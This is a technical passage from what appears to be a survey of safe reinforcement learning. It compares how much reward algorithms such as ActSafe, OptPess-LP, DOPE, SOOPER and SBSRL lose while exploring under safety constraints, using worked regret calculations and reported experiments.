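For ActSafe, $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall from the best policy the learner can reach from its seed. A bound measured against the best safe policy also includes $N-n^*$ times the reward gap between those two policies.

More exploration makes $\varepsilon$ smaller. Suppose $n^* = C/\varepsilon^2$, where $C$ collects everything that doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. If $n^*$ is a small part of $N$, the bound is roughly

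$$\frac{CG}{\varepsilon^2} + N\varepsilon.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\varepsilon$ to zero gives the best choice, and substituting it gives the total:

$$\varepsilon = \Big(\frac{2CG}{N}\Big)^{1/3}, \qquad \text{total} \approx \tfrac32\,(2CG)^{1/3}\,N^{2/3}.$$

This example uses $G = 1$, $C = 100$ and $N = 100{,}000$. These constants are invented, so the results illustrate how the loss behaves but don't predict any real robot's loss.

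| $\varepsilon$ | Exploration episodes | Loss while exploring | Loss afterwards | Total bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 3,000 | 43,000 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 19,000 |
| 0.126 | 6,300 | 6,300 | 11,800 | 18,100 |
| 0.3 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 29,700 | 30,800 |

The best $\varepsilon$ is about 0.126. A modest error in choosing $n^*$ has little effect on the bound, since exploring for 10,000 episodes instead of 6,300 raises it by only about 5 per cent. If the robot runs eight times as long, the length of the best exploration phase and the total bound both grow about fourfold.

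A learner could instead pursue reward from the start, with a policy that falls short by $\sqrt{C/n}$ in episode $n$. It would learn equally fast, since it also takes $C/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to get within $\varepsilon$. Its total loss would be about $2\sqrt{CN}$, or 6,300.

| | Explore-then-commit | Reward from the start |
|---|---|---|
| First 6,300 episodes | 6,300 | 1,600 |
| Remaining 93,700 episodes | 11,800 | 4,700 |
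| Total | 18,100 | 6,300 |

More than half of the difference arises after the switch, because only the second learner keeps improving. A learner that explored for 6,300 episodes and then improved at the second learner's rate would lose about 11,000. The practical version of ActSafe continues to learn after the switch, so it can recover some of the loss. But the comparison assumes that a reward-seeking learner can keep improving. If it gets stuck with the policies it has already certified, its loss per episode stops falling.

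For ActSafe, the bound on total lost reward grows faster than $N^{2/3}$. The theorem's $n^*$ grows faster than $1/\varepsilon^2$ because the information gain and the width of the error band increase during exploration. If $n^* = C/\varepsilon^p$, the same calculation gives a bound that grows like $N^{p/(p+1)}$. In the earlier example, halving $\varepsilon$ took 32 times as many episodes, so $p$ is 5 and the bound grows like $N^{5/6}$. Running the robot 1,000 times as long then multiplies the bound by about 316, compared with 100 under $N^{2/3}$ growth.

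The learner can lose more reward by never certifying the best safe policy than it loses through either term. If that policy earns 0.2 more per episode than the best reachable one, the learner loses about 18,700 more over the 93,700 episodes after the switch, which doubles the total loss.

### What separate phases cost in a bandit

The figure of 18,100 is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that separate phases are to blame for the larger loss. Garivier and colleagues isolate their effect in a bandit with two arms. The rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the means differ by $\Delta$. Over $N$ rounds, the cumulative regret of the best strategy of each kind grows like $c \ln N/\Delta$, with these values of $c$:

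| | Explore for a fixed number of rounds | Explore until the data favour one arm | Mix exploring and earning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler knows $\Delta$, but not which arm is better | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Gambler doesn't know $\Delta$ | no suitable number exists | 4 | 2 |

If the gambler knows $\Delta$, stopping exploration once the data are clear gives a quarter of the regret of a fixed schedule. The best mixing strategy has half the regret of the best explore-then-commit strategy, whether or not the gambler knows $\Delta$. If the gambler doesn't know that $\Delta = 0.2$ and plays 100,000 rounds, the formula gives a regret of about 230 for explore-then-commit and 115 for mixing.

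The factor of 2 comes from how the gambler collects evidence. A wrong commitment can lose up to $N\Delta$ in reward, so its probability has to be around $1/N$, which takes evidence of $\ln N$. Each pull of an arm supplies evidence of $x^2/2$ against an alternative in which that arm's mean differs by $x$ from its actual value.

The explore-then-commit gambler pulls both arms equally often while exploring. The hardest alternative to rule out is that both estimated means are off by $\Delta/2$ and the arm that looks worse is slightly better. Each pull supplies $\Delta^2/8$ of evidence against this alternative, so the gambler needs $8\ln N/\Delta^2$ pulls to accumulate $\ln N$. Half of these pulls go to the worse arm and lose $\Delta$ each on average, so the regret is $4\ln N/\Delta$.

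A gambler who mixes exploration with exploitation pulls the better arm most of the time, which adds no regret and gives a nearly exact estimate of its mean. The gambler can then be wrong about which arm is better only if the estimate of the worse arm's mean is off by the full $\Delta$. Each pull of the worse arm provides $\Delta^2/2$ of log-likelihood evidence against that possibility, so $2\ln N/\Delta^2$ pulls are enough, for a regret of $2\ln N/\Delta$.

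These results describe the long run. Garivier and colleagues also simulated the strategies 400,000 times with $\Delta = 0.2$. In short runs, the explore-then-commit strategy that didn't know $\Delta$ did very well, and the others overtook it only when $N\Delta^2$ was much larger than 10, which here means well over 250 rounds.

With more arms, the penalty can be smaller. If $K-1$ arms are all equally inferior, a good explore-then-commit strategy has at most $1 + 1/\sqrt{K-1}$ times the lowest possible regret in the long run. For 101 arms, this bound is 1.1. Garivier and colleagues conjecture that the factor stays near 2 if two arms are much better than all the others.

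Separating the phases therefore increases regret by a constant factor in the two-armed bandit, whereas in the example with $N^{2/3}$ the disadvantage grows with $N$. Even for the least favourable $\Delta$, Garivier and colleagues bound the regret by about $32\sqrt N$ for explore-then-commit and $33\sqrt N$ for mixing. The disadvantage is smaller in the bandit because each exploratory pull loses little reward when the arms are hard to tell apart. If two arms differ by 0.01, telling them apart takes many pulls, but each wrong pull loses only 0.01. A robot, however, may have to give up a whole episode's reward to refine a prediction worth 0.01. Stopping rules that take the reward into account, such as ES², can avoid some exploration that loses more reward than it gains.

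Garivier and colleagues think their result strongly suggests that explore-then-commit is also suboptimal in more complicated problems. But safe reinforcement learning differs in an important way, because a learner that mixes exploring with earning reward may never certify the best policy.

### What low cumulative regret costs at the end

The reward lost during exploration can also buy a better final choice. For bandits with at least three arms that pay either 0 or 1, Bubeck and colleagues put the conflict between the two kinds of regret into a formula. Suppose a strategy guarantees a cumulative regret of at most a constant times $g(n)$ on every such problem. Then for some order of the arms, its expected simple regret after $n$ rounds is at least

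$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D\,g(n)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two best arms and $D$ is a constant that depends on the problem. For the strategies with the lowest cumulative regret, $g(n) = \ln n$, so the bound falls only like a power of $n$. If the gambler pulls all arms equally often and then picks the one with the best average, simple regret falls exponentially.

The proof uses the possibility that the best arm pays nothing every time the gambler tries it. Suppose there are three arms and 1,000 rounds, and the best arm pays half the time. A gambler who wants low cumulative regret might drop that arm after seven failures in a row, which have a probability of just under 1 per cent. Equal sampling gives the arm 333 pulls, and the probability that they all fail is about $10^{-100}$.

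The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) concludes from this relation that the two kinds of regret require different algorithms. It describes Successive Rejects, an algorithm for simple regret that runs in $K-1$ phases for $K$ arms and drops one arm after each phase.

The conflict appears only in the long run, when simple regret is usually too small for a computer to represent. In Bubeck and colleagues' simulations with 20 arms, the strategy designed for low cumulative regret also had lower simple regret at moderate numbers of rounds, because it soon focused on the promising arms. A designer therefore can't assume that pure exploration will give a robot a better final policy after a few thousand episodes. The risk of never certifying the best policy is a stronger reason to explore.

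Exploration can also be spread out over time. Bubeck and colleagues turn any strategy with vanishing simple regret into one whose average loss per round also vanishes. The gambler explores for one round before each run of exploitation, and the runs last one round, then two, then three, and so on. After 100,000 rounds, the gambler has spent only about 450 on exploration, without needing to know $N$. A robot that needed 6,300 exploration episodes to certify a good policy would take about 20 million episodes in total on this schedule, so its designer would want it to explore more often.

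### Reward before and after ActSafe's switch

As and colleagues plot the reward and cost of ActSafe's current policy during training, estimating both from 50 episodes after each epoch. Until exploration ends, the reward curve shows what the robot happens to earn while it gathers information. The area between this part of the curve and the reward of the best safe policy is the reward lost to exploration. They compare methods by the level of reward each reaches and do not report cumulative regret.

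| Task | Compared with | ActSafe's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym, frequent rewards, simple robot | LAMBDA | slightly lower |
| Safety Gym, frequent rewards, four-legged robot | LAMBDA | moderately lower |
| Safety Gym, sparse rewards | a greedy learner | much higher in all three tasks |
| Cartpole, sparse rewards | greedy and random learners | higher, since the others found only trivial policies |
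| Cartpole, sparse rewards | an optimistic learner | higher |

In the Safety Gym tasks, a robot uses camera images to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box to a target. In the versions with frequent rewards, it earns reward whenever it gets closer. LAMBDA, an earlier model-based algorithm, pursues reward without a separate exploration phase. Over ten runs with the simple robot, it earned slightly more reward than ActSafe but had much higher safety costs. The algorithms CPO and BSRP-Lag also broke the constraint more than ActSafe did. For the four-legged robot, the comparison covers only two of the tasks because all the rival algorithms failed to push the box.

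As and colleagues suggest that ActSafe's lower reward reflects the caution needed to stay safe. The comparison with LAMBDA can't show how much of the difference comes from the exploration phase, because LAMBDA also uses a different planner, the augmented Lagrangian, which earned slightly more reward than LBSGD when ActSafe used it. Even with its exploration phase, ActSafe earned no more reward than LAMBDA on these tasks, where the robot is rewarded for each step towards the goal and so has a signal to follow from the beginning.

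The sparse versions remove most of that signal. The robot gets reward for progress towards the goal only within 0.45 of it, and in the button task only within 0.1 of the button. The greedy learner collects data by seeking this reward alone, so it has almost nothing to guide it until it gets close to a target. In the box task, the robot still gets reward for moving the box closer to its target, but none for approaching the box from far away.

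In sparse Cartpole, the learner earns a reward only when the pole is up and the cart is near the centre. As and colleagues add a penalty for large actions to make exploration harder. Until the learner has swung the pole up, it receives only the penalty, so the best plan it knows is to keep still. ActSafe explored for 1,000 of about 5,000 episodes and then found a good policy. Random actions were unsafe at first and still were not enough to learn a useful model.

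The optimistic learner is the most informative comparison with ActSafe because it explores and seeks reward at the same time, by adding a bonus for uncertainty to the reward. It found a useful policy but did worse than ActSafe. This is some evidence that a separate exploration phase helps, but it comes from only one task, and the result may depend on the size of the bonus. Vignola and colleagues point out that such methods are often sensitive to their settings and may explore too much or exploit too early.

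### The complaint about early performance

In January 2026, Wendl and colleagues objected that earlier guarantees apply only at the end of training and allow "arbitrarily poor performance during exploration". They cite ActSafe and SAILR, a 2021 algorithm that hands control to a backup policy when needed. In May 2026, Vignola and colleagues made a milder complaint, that pure exploration "may sacrifice reward performance in the early stages of learning". Yarden As and Andreas Krause, who worked on ActSafe, co-authored both papers.

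The objection is correct about ActSafe's theorem, which holds even if the agent earns no reward during exploration. The guarantee applies only after $n^*$ episodes, and $n^*$ can be so large that a robot might wear out first.

It is less clear how poor early performance is in practice, since informative routes can also be rewarding. Wendl and colleagues consider poor reward during learning tolerable, but not poor safety. They prove a bound on cumulative regret for their algorithm, SOOPER. Vignola and colleagues' algorithm, SBSRL, explores only when the reward-seeking policy is not informative enough, which encourages higher early reward, but its guarantee also concerns simple regret.

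### When exploration pays for itself

Whether the early loss is worthwhile depends on what the robot would otherwise do. Suppose the owner could keep using a policy that loses $g$ per episode, such as the safe seed. Exploring costs up to $G - g$ more per episode, and the final policy then saves at least $g - \varepsilon$ per episode. The exploration phase has paid for itself after at most

$$\frac{n^*(G-g)}{g-\varepsilon}$$

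further episodes. For the example with $G = 1$, 6,300 exploration episodes and $\varepsilon = 0.126$:

| Loss per episode of the existing policy | Episodes after the switch until exploring has paid off |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8,400 |
| 0.2 | 68,000 |
| 0.1 | no guarantee that it ever does |

In the last row, the existing policy performs better than the new one is guaranteed to, so the owner would need a smaller $\varepsilon$ and a longer exploration phase to be sure of a gain.

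In a long deployment, exploring is therefore better than keeping a policy that never improves. The same formula applies to a reward-seeking learner that is stuck, like the robot that keeps to the wall and never learns what happens on the rug, but not to one that keeps improving. If the improving learner's loss falls like $\sqrt{C/n}$, its advantage over explore-then-commit grows with the length of the deployment.

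A separate exploration phase can also be worthwhile if the robot will have many tasks under the same constraint, because it only has to be done once. If the 100,000 episodes are divided into 50 tasks of 2,000 episodes each, a reward-seeking learner that starts afresh on each task loses about $2\sqrt{100 \times 2{,}000} \approx 900$ per task, or 45,000 in total. The bound for explore-then-commit remains 18,100. A reward-seeking learner that keeps its model between tasks would lose less than 45,000, particularly if the tasks involve the same states, but it would still have to explore whenever a new task involved unfamiliar ones.

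With sparse rewards, exploring may lose almost no more reward than learning greedily. A greedy learner that never finds the reward loses nearly the maximum in every episode, so $g$ is close to $G$ and the payback time is close to zero. On sparse Cartpole, the greedy learner found only a trivial policy, so ActSafe lost little reward relative to it by exploring for 1,000 episodes, apart from any penalties for large actions.

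## Methods that earn reward while they explore

A learner doesn't need a separate exploration phase if it explores and earns reward in every episode. It chooses among the policies it can certify as safe, and runs the one with the highest estimated reward after adding a bonus for policies it knows little about. In the wall-and-rug example, a learner that gives the slow rug route too small a bonus stays by the wall forever. If the bonus is too large, the learner ignores the reward, as ActSafe does while it explores.

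### OptPess-LP: a bonus on reward and a penalty on cost

For problems with finitely many states, Efroni and colleagues kept cumulative regret to the order of $\sqrt N$ over $N$ episodes, but their bound on the total excess over the budget grew at the same rate. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) presented OptPess-LP, an algorithm that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, achieves the same growth in regret without exceeding the budget in any episode. Like SWEET, it starts from a baseline policy $\pi_0$ whose cost is known to be below the budget $d$ by a margin $\kappa$. Here the reward and cost of each step are at most 1, so $\kappa$ can be as large as the number of steps $T$.

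One episode goes as follows:

1. The learner estimates transitions, rewards and costs from its visit counts. It gives each state-action pair an error radius $\beta = \sqrt{Z/N_t(s,a)}$, where $Z$ is a logarithmic factor.
2. It raises the estimated cost of the pair by $(1+ST)\beta$ and the estimated reward by $\alpha\beta$, with
$$\alpha = 1 + ST + \frac{4T(1+ST)}{\kappa}.$$
3. It adds up the raised costs for the baseline. If the total is $d-\kappa/2$ or more, it runs the baseline.
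4. Otherwise it uses linear programming to find the policy with the highest raised reward among those whose raised cost is at most $d$, and runs that policy.

Ordinary estimation errors account for the first two terms of $\alpha$. The third term keeps the learner from getting stuck. Suppose the best policy $\pi^*$ uses the whole budget and meets a total error radius of $B$ in an average episode. The penalties can then push its cost over the budget by up to $2(1+ST)B$, so it fails the test. A mixture that follows $\pi^*$ with probability $w$ and the baseline otherwise passes if

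$$w\cdot 2(1+ST)B \le (1-w)\,\frac{\kappa}{2}.$$

At the largest such $w$, the mixture gives up at most $(1-w)T = w\cdot 4T(1+ST)B/\kappa$ in reward. The third term of $\alpha$ adds exactly this amount to the mixture's estimated reward. A certified mixture's estimated reward is therefore at least the true reward of $\pi^*$, and the learner runs either that mixture or a policy with an even higher estimate. In the wall-and-rug example, such a bonus would raise the slow route's estimated reward to include what the quick route might earn later.

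### The opening stretch on the baseline

The rule in step 3 is the same as SWEET's, and it can keep the learner on the baseline for a very long time. In a problem with 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps, a budget of 3 and a baseline cost of 1, where the baseline always follows the same route, the penalties along that route must add up to less than 1 before the learner may try anything else. Each of the ten steps has a penalty of $101\beta$. With $\delta = 0.05$ and a billion episodes in total, $Z$ is about 34, and the learner has to run the baseline about 35 million times.

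When Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented OptPess-LP in *DOPE*, it chose the baseline for long stretches, during which its regret grew in proportion to the number of episodes. Liu, Zhou and colleagues had reported no experiments.

The regret bound for OptPess-LP is

$$R(N) = \tilde O\Big(\frac{T^3}{\kappa}\sqrt{S^3AN}\Big),$$

plus a term that does not grow with $N$. The bound counts the episodes on the baseline too. Compared with the best of the bounds that Liu, Zhou and colleagues list for methods that may exceed the budget, the leading term has an extra factor of $T/\kappa$ or $\sqrt S/\kappa$, depending on the method. With 20 steps and a margin of 4, $T/\kappa$ is 5.

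A second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, applies when the designer knows that a strictly safe policy exists and knows its cost, but does not have the policy. In episode $n$, it lowers the budget by an amount that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt n$. Instead of solving a linear program, it puts a penalty weight on cost and raises that weight after violations. Its regret bound has the same leading term, and its total violation stays below a constant however long it runs. Single episodes can still exceed the budget, because the total lets episodes under budget offset those over it.

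### DOPE and the newer bounds

Bura and colleagues' DOPE algorithm also needs a baseline with a known margin. It counts visits, penalises costs and adds a bonus to rewards in the same way, with two changes.

The first is a smaller cost penalty. For a pair tried $n$ times, with an estimated probability $\hat p$ for each next state, the penalty is

$$\sqrt{\frac{L'}{n}} + T\sum_{s'}\left(\sqrt{\frac{4\,\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\,L}{n}} + \frac{14L}{3n}\right),$$

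where $L$ and $L'$ are logarithmic factors. If an action always leads to the same state, $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is zero and most of the penalty shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. In the example with a fixed route, the baseline's penalties fall below 1 after about 170,000 episodes, a two-hundredth of the earlier figure.

The second change is optimism about the dynamics. OptPess-LP plans with its estimated transition probabilities, whereas DOPE searches over policies and all transition probabilities within the error bounds, then takes the most favourable combination that meets the penalised budget. The learner can therefore try a route that looks good only if the rug grips slightly better than the data suggest. The penalty on cost still keeps the real episode within the budget with high probability.

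These changes reduce the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt S$, and Bura and colleagues report that DOPE easily outperformed the earlier methods in simulation. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism and Reward Optimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) removed another factor of $\sqrt T$. The last column of the table gives the number of episodes after which the bound on the average shortfall drops to 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, for 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and $\kappa = 4$.

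| Result | Cumulative regret | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | $T^3\sqrt{S^3AN}/\kappa$ | 16 trillion |
| DOPE | $T^3S\sqrt{AN}/\kappa$ | 160 billion |
| Yu, Lee and colleagues | $T^{2.5}S\sqrt{AN}/\kappa$ | 8 billion |
| Lower bound for any method | $T^{1.5}\sqrt{SAN}$ | 3.2 million |

If the margin is a fixed share of $T$, the newest upper bound exceeds the lower bound by only a factor of $\sqrt S$. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* extends the $\sqrt N$ rate to problems with too many states to count, if the transitions, rewards and costs depend linearly on known features.

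### A floor on reward

None of these bounds prevents a poor episode early on. Conservative exploration prevents one by requiring the learner to earn at least a fixed share of what an existing baseline policy earns. In the bandit version that Liu, Zhou and colleagues describe, the requirement applies to the running total. If the baseline earns 5 per episode and the share is 90 per cent, a learner that follows the baseline for nine episodes has earned 45. That is also the minimum for ten episodes, so the learner can earn nothing in the tenth and still meet the requirement.

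*Near-Optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) imposes the floor in every episode. Its algorithm, StepMix, runs a mixture of the baseline and an optimistic policy. In the example, the baseline earns 5 and the mixture's expected reward must be at least 4.5. If the optimistic policy is guaranteed to earn only 2, StepMix can give it a weight of one sixth. The weight can rise to one half when the guarantee reaches 4, and StepMix can drop the baseline when it reaches 4.5. Cumulative regret grows at nearly the best rate possible without the floor.

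A designer can express a floor on reward as a cost budget by defining the cost of a step as the reward it fails to earn. An explore-then-commit learner that knows the reward could therefore adopt the same floor as a second constraint. It would lose less reward per exploration episode but need more episodes, because the floor also rules out informative policies that earn little.

### E4: explore, exploit or escape

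Bossens and Bishop (2021), in *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E4)*, let the learner change its aim as it goes. A state counts as known once the learner has tried its actions often enough to predict the results. The learner keeps three policies:

- The exploitation policy earns reward within the known states.
- The exploration policy heads for unknown states.
- The escape policy leads from an unknown state back to known ones.

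E4 extends E3, an older algorithm without constraints. E3's central argument is that the learner needs to explore only if no policy that stays within the known states is nearly optimal. In that case, a better policy must have a fair chance of leaving those states, so some exploration policy can reach an unknown state reasonably quickly.

E4 plans all three policies against the worst model that fits the data. Bossens and Bishop prove that it finds a near-optimal safe policy in polynomial time while satisfying the constraints throughout. Their guarantee bounds sample complexity but not cumulative regret. The escape policy resembles Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that their Mars rover be able to return home. It is only as reliable as the designer's assumptions about unknown states.

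### SOOPER: a prior policy that can take over

In continuous problems, the learner can't count visits, and certifying complete policies is difficult. SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues, checks single actions instead. It relies on a conservative prior policy $\pi_p$ that can take over in the middle of an episode.

Before each action, the learner adds up the cost so far and a pessimistic estimate $Q_n(s_t,a_t)$ of the cost still to come if it takes the proposed action and then follows the prior policy. The prior policy takes over for the rest of the episode if

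$$\sum_{i<t}\gamma^i c(s_i,a_i) + \gamma^t Q_n(s_t,a_t) \ge d,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The estimate $Q_n$ includes the penalty for model uncertainty described earlier. With a budget of 10 and no discounting, a drive among tyres might go like this:

| Position | Cost so far | Pessimistic cost to come | Sum | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 4 | 4 | learner |
| Approaching the tyres | 1 | 7 | 8 | learner |
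| Next to a tyre | 3 | 8 | 11 | prior policy |

At the second position, the learner had checked that it could take one more action and still hand over within the budget. The check weighted each possible next state by its probability, so the expected cost stays below 10. An unlucky run can still have a higher cost, as in the third row.

ActSafe must certify that a policy is safe for the whole episode before running it. SOOPER can start an episode with a policy that would fail this test, collect data until the risk becomes too great, and then switch to the prior policy for the rest of the episode.

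### A simulated problem without a constraint

The learner plans in a simulated version of the task that ends as soon as the prior policy would take over. The learner then receives a final reward equal to the least that the prior policy would earn from there under any plausible model. If one route earns 3 before the takeover and the prior policy would earn at least 4 afterward, that route is worth 7. A route that earns 9 without a takeover is better, so the learner has a reason to look for it.

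Because takeovers enforce safety, the simulated problem has no constraint of its own, and ordinary reinforcement learning methods can solve it. The learner maximises a single objective:

$$\tilde J_r(\pi) + (\lambda_{\text{explore}}+\lambda_{\text{expand}})\,W_n(\pi).$$

Here $\tilde J_r(\pi)$ is the discounted total reward that the best-guess model predicts for the policy in the simulated problem, and $W_n(\pi)$ is the discounted total model uncertainty along the predicted route. The weight $\lambda_{\text{explore}}$ accounts for errors in predicted reward. The weight $\lambda_{\text{expand}}$, like the third term of $\alpha$ in OptPess-LP, credits the learner for collecting data that will make takeovers rarer.

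Wendl and colleagues removed the early ending in Cartpole and in a simulated race car task to test its effect. Without it, the learner received no signal that the prior policy kept taking over. The learner's policy continued to incur high costs and did not reach the best safe performance.

### SOOPER's regret bound

With probability at least $1-\delta$, SOOPER stays within the budget in every episode and its cumulative regret is at most

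$$R(N) \le O\big(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N\big),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the maximal information gain from about $N\log N$ steps. The proof splits the shortfall in an episode into two parts. One is the reward that the best policy itself would lose if the prior policy took over from it needlessly. The other is the learner's shortfall in the simulated problem. Both shrink with the model's uncertainty along the route that the robot actually takes. The total shortfall in an episode is at most a constant times $\beta^6$ times this uncertainty, where $\beta$ is the width of the error band. As in ActSafe's proof, the uncertainties add up to about $\sqrt{N\Gamma}$ at most. Since $\beta^2$ grows like $\Gamma$, the product is $\Gamma^3\sqrt{N\Gamma}$, which is the bound.

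Wendl and colleagues call this growth sublinear, meaning that the average regret per episode goes to zero. This holds only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$. Smooth kernels such as the squared exponential satisfy this condition. With a Matérn kernel, the smoothness parameter $\nu$ must exceed three times the number of inputs. For the pendulum, that means $\nu > 9$, whereas ActSafe's theorem requires only $\nu > 3$. Even for a linear kernel with three inputs, $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$ stays above $N$ until about $10^{14}$ episodes, ignoring constants.

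SOOPER's regret is measured against the best safe policy, not just the best one reachable through a chain of certified neighbours. This requires the prior policy's cost from every state to be no higher than the best safe policy's. If its cost is higher from some state, SOOPER converges to the best policy from which the prior policy can always take over within the budget.

The theorem guarantees little about the first few thousand episodes. With the values used earlier for the cost penalty ($\gamma = 0.99$, four state coordinates, $\beta = 2$, noise of 0.1) and the remaining constants set to 1, the formulas give $\lambda_{\text{explore}} \approx 36{,}000$ and $\lambda_{\text{expand}} \approx 6\times10^{16}$. No policy can earn more than 100 in total, yet an uncertainty of $10^{-14}$ at a single step would add about 600 to the objective. A learner with these weights would explore almost without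 regard to reward until its model was nearly perfect, much as ActSafe does. SOOPER's good early performance in practice therefore depends on much smaller weights, which the proof does not cover.

Wendl and colleagues varied the weight in Cartpole and measured cumulative regret. An intermediate value worked best, because a small weight left the safe region too small and a large one wasted episodes on exploration. The choice mattered less as training went on.

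### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

The main experiments cover five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a point robot that must avoid hazards. In each task, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior policy with altered physics, such as a different pole length, and then let the learner continue under the true dynamics. They compared SOOPER with SAILR and with two standard CMDP solvers, CRPO and a primal-dual method, which have no safety guarantee during learning. They started all methods from the same prior policy and ran each experiment five times. SOOPER was the only method to satisfy the constraint in all five tasks, and it earned about as much reward as, or more than, any other method that was safe on the same task.

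SOOPER also remained safe in tests that its theory does not cover, with random disturbances of up to 0.25 added to actions that range from $-1$ to $1$. The proof assumes that noise simply adds to the next state, which is not true of noise in the actions.

SOOPER had to drive a real remote-controlled car to a goal behind three tyres, sending a new command 60 times a second. Its prior policy came from a simulator. Over five runs, SOOPER ended with about twice the prior policy's reward and kept the average cost within the budget throughout. In a second experiment on the car, the prior policy came from 25,000 recorded steps, roughly ten minutes of driving, and SOOPER again improved on it safely.

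Some of SOOPER's early reward comes from the prior policy rather than from how it explores. In one test, Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal that a point robot had to find. SOOPER learned the new task when it started from the old policy, but failed to converge within 200 episodes when it learned a policy from scratch and kept the old one only as a fallback. ActSafe might also do better in its early episodes if it started from a prior policy, but Wendl and colleagues did not test ActSafe.

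### SBSRL: safety in every sampled model

SBSRL, by Vignola and colleagues, has no fallback policy and no bonus. The learner draws $M$ complete models of the dynamics at random before the first episode and keeps them throughout. After each episode, it clips every model to the current error band, so that models which contradict the data move towards the truth. It then solves

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi,\mu_n) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi,f^m_n) \le d - \Delta_\zeta \ \text{ for } m = 1,\dots,M \quad\text{and}\quad W_n(\pi) \ge w_n.$$

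The learner estimates reward with its best-guess model $\mu_n$ and cost with every sampled model $f^m_n$. In the last condition, $W_n(\pi)$ is the total uncertainty along the trajectory that the best-guess model predicts, and $w_n$ is the minimum total uncertainty required for an episode.

The cost condition works if at least one sample lies within a small distance $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere. The reduction

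$$\Delta_\zeta = \zeta\sqrt{d_s}\,\frac{T^2C_{\max}}{\sigma}$$

covers the remaining difference, where $d_s$ is the number of state coordinates, $C_{\max}$ the highest cost of a step and $\sigma$ the noise. For two coordinates, 20 steps, costs of at most 1 and noise of 0.1, this is about $5{,}700\,\zeta$. To give up no more than 1 unit of the budget, the learner needs a sample within 0.0002 of the truth.

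Such a sample is rare. If $e^{-\varphi(\zeta)}$ is the probability that a random function from the Gaussian process stays within $\zeta$ of zero, the proof needs

$$M \ge \frac{\log\delta}{\log\big(1-e^{-d_s(B^2/2+\varphi(\zeta))}\big)}$$

samples, where $B$ is the bound on the complexity of the dynamics. With $B = 2$, two coordinates, $\delta = 0.05$ and an optimistic $\varphi(\zeta) = 5$, that is 3.6 million. With $B = 5$, it is nearly 5 quadrillion. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large, and use 30 samples with Gaussian processes and 5 neural networks in larger tasks. Their safety in practice therefore rests on experiments, as ActSafe's does.

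### Exploration as a constraint

The condition $W_n(\pi)\ge w_n$ affects the learner's choice only when the most rewarding policy has an uncertainty below $w_n$. Suppose the wall route has a reward of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.1, while the slow rug route has a reward of 3 and an uncertainty of 2.0. If $w_n = 0.5$, the learner must take the rug route. With $w_n = 0.05$, it takes the wall route until that route's uncertainty falls below 0.05, and then tries the rug route.

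The condition also determines when exploration stops. Once no certified policy meets it, the learner has estimated all of them well, so it drops the condition and commits to the most rewarding one. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose the number of exploration episodes $n^*$ in advance.

For a final error of $\varepsilon$, the theory sets

$$w_n = \frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma}{2\,G_{\max}T\beta_n},$$

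where $G_{\max}$ is the largest reward or cost of a step. With $\varepsilon = 1$, $\sigma = 0.1$, 20 steps, $G_{\max}=1$ and $\beta_n = 2$, this is 0.00125. So whereas SOOPER's theoretical weights make it explore almost exclusively, SBSRL's theoretical threshold leaves it greedy most of the time. That can be slow. Reducing the wall route's uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.00125 takes about 6,400 times as much data if uncertainty falls with the square root of the amount, and the learner would gather all of it before trying the rug.

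Vignola and colleagues tune the threshold and keep it fixed during training. On Pendulum, a very small value slowed learning. With a very large value, no certified policy could meet the condition after a few episodes, so the learner became purely greedy. A poor choice of threshold should not affect safety, because the cost condition is separate.

### Why SBSRL needs no count of expansions

The theorem for SBSRL bounds simple regret. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the learner stays safe in every episode and stops after a number of episodes $n$ that satisfies

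$$n \ge C\,\frac{\gamma_n^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

with $\gamma_n$ for the maximal information gain and $C$ for a constant that depends on the problem. Its final policy then earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy in a reachable set. ActSafe's requirement grows in the same way with $\gamma_n$ and $\varepsilon$, but it has an extra factor of $m+1$ for the rounds of expansion.

The factor disappears because the learner cannot stop after certifying only part of a path of policies with enough slack. Suppose a continuous path leads from the safe start to a better policy, and every policy on it has a cost below the budget by a slack $\xi$ slightly larger than $\varepsilon + \Delta_\zeta$. If the learner stopped with only part of the path certified, there would be a certified policy and an uncertified one arbitrarily close together. The certified policy has little uncertainty, or the learner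 would not have stopped, so its neighbour has little too. The sampled models then predict the neighbour's cost to within about $\varepsilon$, so its slack is enough for it to pass the test, which contradicts the assumption that it was uncertified.

This argument does not depend on the learner seeking reward, so a learner that only explored would get the same bound if it used the same cost test and stopping rule. The theorem also does not limit the reward lost before the learner stops, so the claim that SBSRL performs better early on is supported only by its experiments.

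### Direct comparisons

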